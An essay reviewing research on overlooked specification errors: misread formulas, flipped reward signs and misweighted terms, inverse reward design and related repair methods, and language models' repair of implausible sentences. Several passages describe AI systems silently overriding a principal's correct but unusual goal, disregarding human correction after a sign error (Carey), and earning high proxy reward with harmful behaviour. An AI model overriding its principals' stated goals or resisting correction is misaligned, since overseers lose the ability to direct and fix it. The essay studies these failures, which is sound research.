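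The illusion depends on how well the wrong word fits. Erickson and Mattson, who first described it in 1981, found that it disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon. Reviewers would probably miss a plus in place of a minus, as readers miss Moses, because either sign could stand in the same position. They might notice a weight of 5,000 in the clinic's formula, but they would miss a weight of 50.

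Presentation and expertise also affect how many errors people catch. When Erickson and Mattson moved the name to the start of a statement and asked whether it was true, the error rate fell from 52.3% to 26.5%. Speckmann and Unkelbach review research in which people also caught more errors when the text was harder to read and when they were experts in the subject.

### Formal rules that look right

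Engineers sometimes write a robot's rules in a formal logic, partly because they believe people can read and check them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers that made this claim about temporal logics, which express what must be true and when. None of the 25 relevant papers had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

The experiment had 62 adult participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a series of positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of rules for the blue team. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The rules were invalid if no plan could satisfy them, or if some plan could satisfy them and still lose.

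Participants judged 30 cases each and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the 60 cases in the experiment were valid, so answering "valid" every time without checking the rules would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the participants' average.

The mistakes also leaned towards approval. Participants approved rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan. This differs from silent repair, because these participants may have understood each rule correctly but not looked for a plan that would fail. The practical effect is the same, since the reviewer finds the intended behaviour and stops looking.

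Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to have been the main problem. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were also poor at telling when they had made a mistake. Their confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones (an effect size of 0.09, where 0.2 is usually considered small). Participants familiar with formal methods were very confident in both their correct and their wrong answers.

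Familiarity helped somewhat. Its correlation with the score was 0.28, although scores varied a lot among the people who had it. The task was new to everyone, and practice in looking for failures might have helped more than practice in writing rules. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to people who check real robots. They also did not test flipped signs or wrong weights separately, so the 45% is not a detection rate for either.

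A study of a related notation, linear temporal logic, comes closer to the proposed mechanism. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began it after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while briefly introducing the logic. Nobody pointed it out, although some of the audience knew the logic. The team then asked students and experienced researchers to translate formulas into English and English into formulas.

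| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: formula into English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing: English into formula, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |

One of the formulas, about a panel of coloured lights, was "Red => after(after(after(Red)))". It means only that if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now. Several readers, including researchers, translated it as if it began with "always", so that it applied whenever the red light was on. Leaving out an "always" was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas.

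These two mistakes can hide each other. If a writer forgets the "always" and a reviewer supplies it while reading, they agree about a formula that means something else. Greenman and colleagues did not pair writers with reviewers, so they did not observe this. They also attribute many of the errors to misunderstanding how the logic works, which is different from guessing what a writer wanted. A tool that tests the system against the formula may not expose the problem either because, as they point out, no counterexample appears when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

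Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Vinter and others with computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language. When a specification referred to real things, they tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of following the formal rules. This is the best evidence here that meaningful names can lead a trained reader away from the literal content. Years of experience with formal methods best predicted correct interpretation. A short course helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

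### A sign that is one character long

In the clinic's line of code, the comment and both variable names match the intention, and only the position of the 5 is wrong. A flipped sign is an even smaller error, a single character. A programmer who wants a robot to save energy might write "reward = progress + 0.1 * energy_used". The plus should be a minus, but the rest of the line looks right, so a reviewer who sees "energy" next to a small number may assume it is the usual energy penalty and move on.

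Even a reviewer who reads every character may be unable to tell from one line whether a sign is correct. For example, a programmer can penalize divergence from the original model by maximizing r − βK or minimizing −r + βK, where r is the reward and K is the KL divergence. Both are correct, though the penalty has a minus sign in the first and a plus sign in the second. The reviewer has to know whether the program maximizes or minimizes, which another file may determine. At OpenAI, checking that the penalty still worked would not have revealed the flipped reward.

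Someone who knows the purpose of a calculation and traces it can prove that a sign is wrong, but it is hard to get people to trace it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a language model that reviewed short functions found a planted sign error every time. Models were much less consistent at finding errors that can only be recognized by knowing a convention of the field, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days.

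### A weight with nothing to compare it to

Close reading helps less with errors in a reward's weights. A reviewer can understand 50U + R perfectly and still have no grounds to object, because unless the manager wrote down elsewhere that she meant 5, there is nothing to compare the 50 with. Unit errors are sometimes easier to catch. A nurse should be suspicious of a recorded weight of 44 kilograms for a five-year-old because it is well outside the normal range, but the weights in a reward rarely have a normal range to check against.

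*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people chose numerical rewards to train an agent. All of them had research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards. The agent was on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal was for the agent to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

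Participants designed a reward by setting four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour to train agents, look at the results and change the reward, and they tried about four different rewards on average. Although the study was about design, participants were in effect reviewing their own rewards between attempts.

In the easier layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards made the right policy optimal, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. Overall, 53% of the rewards were wrong for at least one layout. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, so a reward could look correct because the last few layouts had been easy.

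One participant, whom the study calls P25, submitted these numbers:

| State of the agent | P25's reward | Reward that matches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Participant P25 explained while working that it was better for the agent not to be thirsty than not to be hungry, and chose reward values to match. The goal depends only on hunger, so this order of the two middle states is a reversal error, and under P25's reward the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. A reviewer who compared the values with the explanation would find no mistake, because both contain the same error. Like P25, most participants (83%) judged each state by how good it seemed by itself, although the agent maximizes total reward over many steps.

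Another participant, P23, assigned a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. That order looks reasonable, and the reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners, but it fails when they are in opposite corners.

An agent that waits by the water, hungry but not thirsty, earns 0.5 per step. At the food it earns 1 per step and can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, so a meal earns about 5 points more than waiting. It then walks back hungry and thirsty at −0.05 per step, which is 0.55 less than waiting. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food and water were 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, so the walk back loses about 1.7 points in the easiest layout and 5 in the hardest. The longer walk cancels the whole gain from the meal, even without counting the trips on which thirst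 forces the agent to turn back early.

A reviewer could not see this from the four numbers alone, because whether 0.5 is too large depends on the grid's size. Booth and colleagues tested only one simple task, so the failure rate may differ on other tasks. But a real robot's reward usually has more terms and involves less certain distances, so its weights should be harder to check by reading.

Language models now write many such rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward, then revises it based on how the trained policy behaves. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. A reviewer may see a weight change from 0.3 to 0.5 without knowing what it should be.

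### A rising reward curve

Programmers often check a reward by training on it and plotting the score. The plot shows whether the optimizer is getting better at earning that reward, so it looks encouraging even if the reward is wrong. In the clinic example, the score rises even if the formula is wrong, because the scheduling program starts by choosing patients at random and ends with the schedule that the formula rates best, filling all ten slots in both cases.

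| Formula to minimize | Written cost, start to finish | True harm (5U + R), start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5U + R (intended) | 47 → 20 | 47 → 20 |
| U + 5R (reversed) | 73 → 60 | 47 → 60 |
| 0.5U + R (ten times too small) | 17 → 15 | 47 → 60 |
| 50U + R (ten times too large) | 347 → 20 | 47 → 20 |

The written cost falls in every row, but the true harm rises in two. A reviewer who saw only the written cost might prefer 50U + R, because its curve falls furthest. The curve's starting level and slope don't help the reviewer detect these errors, since both change with the weights.

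Looking at the behaviour is a better test, but only if the fault is visible. With the reversed formula, a reviewer would only need to notice that all the urgent patients are still waiting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small test in which two of its authors watched videos of trained robots and rated whether they had done the task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, but 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for simulated humanoids.

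One assistive robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so a reviewer could easily miss a penalty on force that was ten times too small. With humanoids, the score was misleading. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the two raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. Two raters are very few, but a scripted policy that hopped backwards earned a comparable reward, and hardly anyone would mistake that for walking.

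### Reviewing code that a machine wrote

Reviewers increasingly check code written by language models, and labelling code as machine-written seems enough to change how they look at it. In an eye-tracking experiment described in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers looked longer at code with that label, but their reviews were no more thorough.

Some reviewers used the prompt that had supposedly produced the code to guide their review. The prompt separately states what the code should do, so a reviewer can trace the code and compare the two. But a reviewer who has just read "give urgent patients five times the weight" may also expect the next line to do that, and misread it if it doesn't. The experiment did not test which of these happens when the weight is reversed.

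Automated comments may direct reviewers' attention to minor problems instead of serious ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes a controlled study in which expert developers found more minor problems when they had reviews written by a language model, but did not find a greater number of serious ones. The reviews also did not save them time or make them more confident. A flipped sign in a reward can be a very serious problem, but it is unclear from the summary whether the study included one.

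Many changes may get no human reader. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared code changes proposed by people and by AI systems in the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the AI-generated changes received no review, and other AI systems wrote most of the reviews that the rest received.

Data from open-source AI research projects look less alarming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The two studies cover different projects, which may explain much of the disagreement. However, regular contributors to the AI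 research projects submitted more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024, with a median increase of 183%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. So a single wrong character probably gets less attention, even if the share of reviewed changes stays the same.

None of these studies compared how often reviewers find a reversed sign with how often they find a wrong weight, but such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed a change to five files without being told that two of them contained planted bugs. Half saw one bug in the first file and the other in the last, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. Researchers could plant a reversed sign and a wrong weight in the same way, and give only some reviewers comments stating what each line is for. If the reviewers with comments missed more reversed signs than those without,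 that would be direct evidence that they had checked the stated intention against itself rather than against the code.

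## Optimizers that treat the written objective as evidence

When reviewers miss a reversed weight in a reward formula, the optimizer normally optimizes the formula as written. Some researchers have proposed optimizers that would correct such errors by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one, much as a reader treats an odd sentence as evidence of what its writer meant.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a method in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava. Her reward is incomplete rather than wrong, which affects what the method can repair.

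### How inverse reward design works

The method begins with an assumption about designers, namely that they tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this setting the training environment. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. If w* stands for the weights Alice intends, w̃ for the weights she writes and M for the training environment, the chance that she writes w̃ is:

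P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ])

Here φ lists the features of the path that a robot would take in M if it optimized w̃, and w* · φ is the score of that path under the weights Alice intends. E[ ] means the average over the paths the robot might take. The number β measures Alice's skill as a designer. At β = 0 she writes weights at random, and when β is large she almost always writes weights that work well in training.

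The robot then reasons backwards from the weights it received:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

This has the same form as the noisy-channel formula, with a prior for what designers want and an error model for what they write. Together they give the posterior, the probability of each intention given the written reward. Alice's training environment had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same paths there as the one she wrote. The method therefore gives both rewards the same likelihood, and the robot remains uncertain about lava.

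The exact calculation is difficult because the likelihood compares w̃ with every other reward Alice could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. In one of the paper's two shortcuts, the robot works out the best behaviour for w̃ in training and then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

Finally, the robot samples possible rewards from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, because maximizing the average would ignore the uncertainty. Some of the sampled rewards penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

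### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had direct indicators of the terrain. One version only introduced lava. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. A robot using the inverse method reliably avoided lava in both versions and did substantially better than one that took the reward literally.

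Two harder versions had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer intended a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, and the inverse method worked about as well as before. In the other, she first trained a classifier to name the terrain, and both robots did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The inverse method had to work from the classifier's labels, which made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour in training and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

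None of these versions tested a designer who had reversed a weight.

### Why a reversed formula looks deliberate

The method's assumption causes a problem when the clinic manager wants urgent patients first but writes U + 5R. On the ordinary day, with 30 requests for 10 slots, her true cost would be 20 if she wrote the correct formula and 60 if she wrote the reversed one. Reward is negative cost, so with β = 0.1 the two formulas have likelihoods in the ratio exp(−2) to exp(−6). If these are the only formulas she might write, she has a 1.8% chance of writing the reversed one. A manager who wants routine patients first has the same chance of reversing the formula, because her costs also differ by 40.

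Suppose 99% of clinics put urgent patients first. The program's conclusion then depends heavily on β, and on what it assumes the manager tried out:

| Assumption about the manager | Chance of a reversal | Probability that U + 5R was meant as urgent first |
|---|---|---|
| Tested an ordinary day, β = 0.05 | 12% | 93% |
| Tested an ordinary day, β = 0.1 | 1.8% | 64% |
| Tested an ordinary day, β = 0.2 | 0.03% | 3% |
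| Tested only a day with a slot for everyone | 50% | 99% |

With β = 0.2, the reversed formula is strong evidence for the opposite goal. The program's inference assumes that a competent manager would have noticed ten urgent patients without a slot. If she never ran the formula, that assumption fails, but the program can't detect this. The shortcut makes the mistake easy to see, because the program would treat the formula as if it had observed her turning the urgent patients away.

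In the last row, everybody gets a slot, so both formulas produce the same schedule. The choice of formula is then no evidence about priorities, and the conclusion depends on the 99% prior. Inverse reward design can therefore repair a reversal if the program takes into account that the designer's tests could not have exposed it.

The method is better suited to proportion errors. On an ordinary day, any weight above 1 gives the same schedule, so 2, 5 and 50 all remain plausible as the intended weight in 50U + R. If urgent visits later take as long as six routine ones, the choice among these weights will affect the schedule, giving the program a reason to query the weight before relying on the 50.

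Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic mistakes to later work. Reversed relations are one such mistake. In the algebra studies, people reversed relations because of the word order or a mental picture, and the damage a reversed equation would do had no obvious effect on whether they made the error.

### Adding swaps to the error model

A more direct remedy is to give swaps their own probability. Suppose again that 99% of clinics put urgent patients first, and that 5% of managers swap the weights whatever the consequences. Among 10,000 clinics, 9,900 want urgent patients first, and 495 of their managers write U + 5R by mistake. The other 100 clinics want routine patients first, and 95 of their managers write U + 5R correctly. Of the 590 managers who write U + 5R, 495, or about 84%, meant the opposite.

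If the error model rules out swaps, that 84% becomes zero, even with a prior that 99.9% of clinics put urgent patients first. But the swap rate doesn't have to be accurate, because with a 99% prior, any rate above 1% makes "urgent first" the more likely reading.

The program still has to choose a schedule. If it gives the urgent patients their slots, the cost is 20 if the manager meant urgent first and 100 if she meant U + 5R. If it turns them all away, the cost is 60 either way. With an 84% probability that she meant urgent first, the average cost is about 33 for the first schedule and 60 for the second, so a program that minimizes the average cost chooses the first and corrects the error.

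A program that plans for the worst case would undo the repair, because it would choose 60 over a possible 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such planning needs a reference point. If the program compares each schedule with the best one available under the same formula, it gives each group five slots, a compromise that neither kind of manager asked for and that falls 20 points short of the best under either formula.

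A newer form of cautious planning has a related weakness. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, assuming that the written and true rewards are sufficiently correlated. This should help in many cases where the weights are wrong. But when the clinic fills every slot, any change that lowers 5U + R raises U + 5R by the same amount, so the two rewards have a correlation of −1. A set limited to rewards that correlate positively with the written one would exclude the reward the manager meant.

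### Learning the correction from feedback

Some recent methods learn a correction from people's choices instead of trying to guess the designer's mistake. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned term to the written reward. A teacher picks the better clip from each pair of short clips of the robot, and training adjusts the added term until the total reward agrees with these choices.

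They tested a reversal by negating the written reward in a simulated robot task. Ordinary training on the negated reward failed, but with the learned term the robot reached a 100% success rate. The term receives the written reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values go with better behaviour, in effect flipping the sign back. This is strong evidence that a known kind of sign error is repairable, although the teacher in this test was a program that knew the true reward.

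The repair also depends on accurate feedback. In a button-pressing task with a sensible hand-written reward, the method succeeded 98.8% of the time when 10% of the feedback was wrong, but only 46.0% when 15% was. Without a written reward, the rates were 16.0% and 2.3%.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) also learn a correction to the written reward, but each pair they compare contains one run by a policy trained on the current reward and one by a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. If the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, they favor lowering the score of the worse run over raising that of the better one.

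They tested their method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a program gave insulin to a diabetic patient under a reward that put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. Their method matched or beat every alternative, including the one by Cao and colleagues, on all four tasks. They note that inverse reward design assumes that the written reward already leads to near-optimal behaviour, which was not the case in their tasks. The choices again came from a simulated teacher, and the faulty rewards had omissions and wrong priorities, not flipped signs.

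Reversals can occur in feedback labels as well as in formulas. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models them by assuming that people judge two answers correctly but that distraction or tampering sometimes flips the recorded choice, with a probability that depends on the content of the answers.

### Misjudging how the writer communicates

All these error models can be wrong about the person. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a "literal" teacher for a "pedagogic" one or the reverse. A literal teacher just does the task well, while a pedagogic one chooses actions that will help the robot learn. The robot infers a goal from the teacher's actions in either case, so even their "literal" robot, which assumes the teacher is literal, is not a literal executor.

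Suppose a robot must infer whether it may walk on grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show this. With even odds beforehand, a robot that assumes a literal person still gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person rules it out, which is unjustified if the person was literal.

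Milli and Dragan prove that, on any task, a robot that mistakes a pedagogic teacher for a literal one does at least as well as a robot that mistakes a literal teacher for a pedagogic one. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic teacher as with a literal one, because the pedagogic teacher is trying to help it. With a literal teacher, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot, because it correctly assumes that the teacher is literal.

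They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some people only earned points for themselves, while others also earned a bonus if a learner did well after watching them. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, but not significantly.

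One reason seems to be that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people in the first group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the second. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which explained only part of the gap. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help.

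These results concern demonstrations, and a formula may work differently. But inverse reward design also assumes a careful communicator, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to how listeners infer meaning from a speaker's choice of words. By analogy with the demonstration results, a program that assumes a careful manager probably performs worst when the manager wrote the formula hastily and never ran it.

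### Goals that are unusual but correct

A machine that may doubt its objective can also override a correct one. The clinic beside a hospital that takes every urgent patient may really want U + 5R. Under the earlier assumptions, a program that silently repairs the formula makes fewer mistakes overall, but it gets every one of these clinics wrong:

| What the program does | Wrong schedules among 9,900 usual clinics | Wrong schedules among 100 unusual clinics | Questions asked |
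|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the formula | 495 | 5 | 0 |
| Repairs U + 5R silently | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Asks whenever it reads U + 5R | 0 | 5 | 590 |

The program puts urgent patients first whichever formula the unusual manager writes, so she cannot get the policy she wants by writing more carefully. Language models can over-correct in the same way when they rewrite a user's formula.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses both sides of this trade-off. If a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that infers her preferences from them does better on average than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is right. But if none of the preferences its model allows would make an order the best choice, the robot will never follow that order. A scheduling program that cannot represent the neighbouring hospital may be in this position, in which case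 repeating the instruction would not help.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features still eventually did better than obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend richer models and erring towards obedience. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model. If the choices often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the results of the others.

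This reply works less well for a single formula, because the program has no series of orders to learn from. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a partial substitute. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as evidence. One reversed formula among several correct ones would stand out, unless the designer made the same mistake each time.

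Asking the designer is the simplest response, and in the table it leaves only the five unusual managers who swapped their weights by accident. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the program choose questions that ask the designer to compare possible reward functions, and reports substantially better results than with plain inverse reward design. When the weights are reversed, the form of the question probably matters. A manager who misreads U + 5R as "urgent first" could choose it again from a list of formulas, but would be much less likely to choose a schedule that sends all the urgent patients home.

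*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that even a program built to ask for human guidance may disregard human correction if there is a sign error in a part of its code that it does not treat as uncertain.

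## Whether language models repair implausible sentences as people do

An engineer can give an optimizer an error model that allows for swapped weights, but nobody writes one for a chatbot. However, a language model learns from text that contains both sensible statements and people's slips, so training might give it rough equivalents of the prior and the error model. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the kinds of odd sentences that psychologists had already tried on people.

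### ChatGPT and the candle

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) repeated 12 experiments on human language with ChatGPT, in versions from December 2022 to February 2023, and Vicuna, a smaller open model. In one experiment, the models read sentences from the 2013 study by Gibson and colleagues, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", and answered a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether the daughter had received something. Cai, Duan and colleagues ran this experiment, which had 20 test sentences, 1,000 times.

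The table shows how often the answers went against the grammar of the sentence. The figures for people come from the 2013 study.

| Sentences | People | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible, "to" missing (gave the candle the daughter) | about 50% | 92% | 54% |
| Implausible, "to" added (gave the daughter to the candle) | about 40% | 56% | 47% |
| All implausible sentences | 45% | 74% | 50% |
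| Plausible sentences | under 10% | 3% | 37% |

ChatGPT departed from the literal meaning much more often than people did. Like people, it restored a missing "to" more readily than it ignored an extra one. That difference was not significant for Vicuna. Vicuna's overall rate of departing from the literal meaning was 50%, close to the human 45%. But it was probably guessing much of the time, because it also gave the wrong answer for 37% of the plausible sentences, which needed no repair.

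The noisy-channel formula gives a rough idea of the error model that ChatGPT's answers imply. Both implausible sentences describe the same absurd event, so they have the same prior, and any difference in the odds of repair should come from how likely each slip is. With "to" missing, ChatGPT's odds of a repaired reading were 0.92 to 0.08, or 11.5 to 1. With an extra "to", they were 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.3 to 1. ChatGPT therefore answered as if writers dropped the word about nine times as often as they added it, compared with 1.5 times for people. The exact ratios mean little because they come from averages over many sentences, but ChatGPT clearly exaggerated the human pattern.

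ChatGPT's high rate may be partly due to a habit of saying "yes", which is the repaired answer in the example about the daughter. Cai and colleagues mention such a habit as a possible explanation for another of their results. But the habit can't explain why the missing "to" made such a difference, because the question was the same for both sentences.

Another of the experiments let the models report errors in trivia questions such as "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?", although Snoopy is a dog. The instructions said that some questions contained errors, gave an example, and told the model to answer "wrong" to those. ChatGPT did so for 13% of the questions with a closely related wrong word, like "cat", and for 17% of those with a more distant one, like "mouse". Vicuna did so for about 2% of each, and people in an earlier study caught far more errors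 than either model.

Any other answer counted as a miss, even "don't know", so some of the misses may reflect ignorance. But ChatGPT never answered "wrong" to a sound question, which suggests that it needed a lot of evidence before objecting. Together, the two experiments show that an early chatbot could often repair sentences and still report few errors when invited to. They used different material, so they don't show that ChatGPT would have said nothing about the candle.

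### Newer models that also had to do sums

Later models look much more literal, though partly because of how researchers selected and prompted them. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", each joined to two unrelated statements. The models answered a question such as whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so a model could not raise its overall score by habitually answering "yes".

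When the models only had to read and answer, they mostly followed the grammar. This was nearly guaranteed, because Emura and Sugawara included only models that answered at least 70% of the implausible sentences literally and could do simple sums. They excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family that probably powered ChatGPT in the study by Cai and colleagues. They also dropped every sentence type on which accuracy fell below 80%. For all seven models, this removed the type that includes "The mother gave the candle the daughter", on which ChatGPT had been least literal.

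The prompt also encouraged literal answers. In one of its four solved examples, a refrigerator paints a carpenter, and the correct answer to whether the refrigerator painted the carpenter is "yes".

Emura and Sugawara mainly studied how models handle a sentence while doing a second task. They alternated the words with parts of a sum, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In one condition the model could ignore the sums, and in another it had to solve them before answering the question. If the sums affected the model only by cluttering the sentence, both conditions should have harmed performance equally.

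In four of the six remaining sentence types, GPT-4o answered questions about implausible sentences less accurately when it had to solve the sums. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%. The other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, generally did worse when sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them.

The three OpenAI models that drifted made most of their mistakes on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift". GPT-4o also often failed on passives like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the small words, these become "chef send friend gift" and "bartender blend cocktail", which both suggest normal events. Emura and Sugawara conclude that a model with a second task relies more on the main words and on what usually happens. Models might misread formulas in the same way, because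 only the position of the 5 distinguishes U + 5R from 5U + R, but the study did not test formulas.

They attribute the drift to limited resources, as in people with too much to remember. The instructions could be a simpler explanation. In the condition with sums to solve, the prompt told the model to put the sums ahead of the question about the sentence, so GPT-4o may have read the sentence less carefully. Careless reading would produce much the same results as a shortage of resources, because it would do little damage on plausible sentences, which a guess based on common sense gets right anyway.

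Emura and Sugawara also gave 33 people a version of the task with only one-digit sums, and kept the data from the 14 who met the same accuracy requirements. When they only had to read, these participants correctly answered 95% of the questions about plausible sentences and 92% of those about implausible ones. When they also did sums, the figures fell to 82% and 75%. The gap grew from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, in the same direction as for GPT-4o, but the researchers did not run a statistical test because there were so few participants.

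Those 14 people were also far more literal than the participants in 2013. Emura and Sugawara had excluded the participants who did poorly and the sentences that invite the most repairs. Those exclusions can make people look as literal as a model, even though people haven't become more literal since 2013.

### Sentences that fool people

The sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" fools most readers, so it can also test whether models read as people do. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested it on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now mainly of historical interest. They measured the probability each model gave to the text rather than asking it questions, assuming that a model would accept the sentences it found more probable.

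They used two measures. The surprisal of a word is high when the model gave it a low probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal over a whole sentence, so two sentences can have the same perplexity even when one ends in a far more surprising word. For example, a model might give the words of one four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/64, and those of another 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 1, 1 and 6 in the first sentence and 2, 2, 2 and 3 in the second. Both average 2.25, so the perplexity is the same.

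Zhang and colleagues counted a model as tricked if it gave the illusion a better score than a similar sentence that people reject. For the head injury sentence, the comparison was "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored". They also tested the comparative illusion ("More people have been to Russia than I have") and a third type, "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". The word "ever" needs a negation, but the "no" is in the wrong part of the sentence to supply it.

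| Illusion | Tricked, by perplexity | Tricked, by surprisal at a key word |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | BERT, RoBERTa | none |
| Head injuries | none | RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| Misplaced "no" | none | all four |

Neither measure shows all three illusions in any model, but this doesn't mean the models interpreted the sentences correctly. Adding a "not" to the sentence about head injuries ("too trivial to not be ignored") makes its literal meaning sensible. With sentences of this kind, the models preferred the nonsensical versions, as if the "not" were hardly there. A model that gives so little weight to a "not" can avoid an illusion without understanding the sentence, and it would not help a writer who had left out a "not" by mistake.

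In *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, Cong and Rayz asked a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate comparative illusions from 1 to 7. The human ratings below are approximate because they read them off charts in an earlier study.

| More Brazilians made sandwiches than … | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Americans did (a sound sentence) | 6.5 | 5.55 |
| the Americans did (a strong illusion) | 5.5 | 5.50 |
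| the American did (a weak illusion) | 4.5 | 5.10 |

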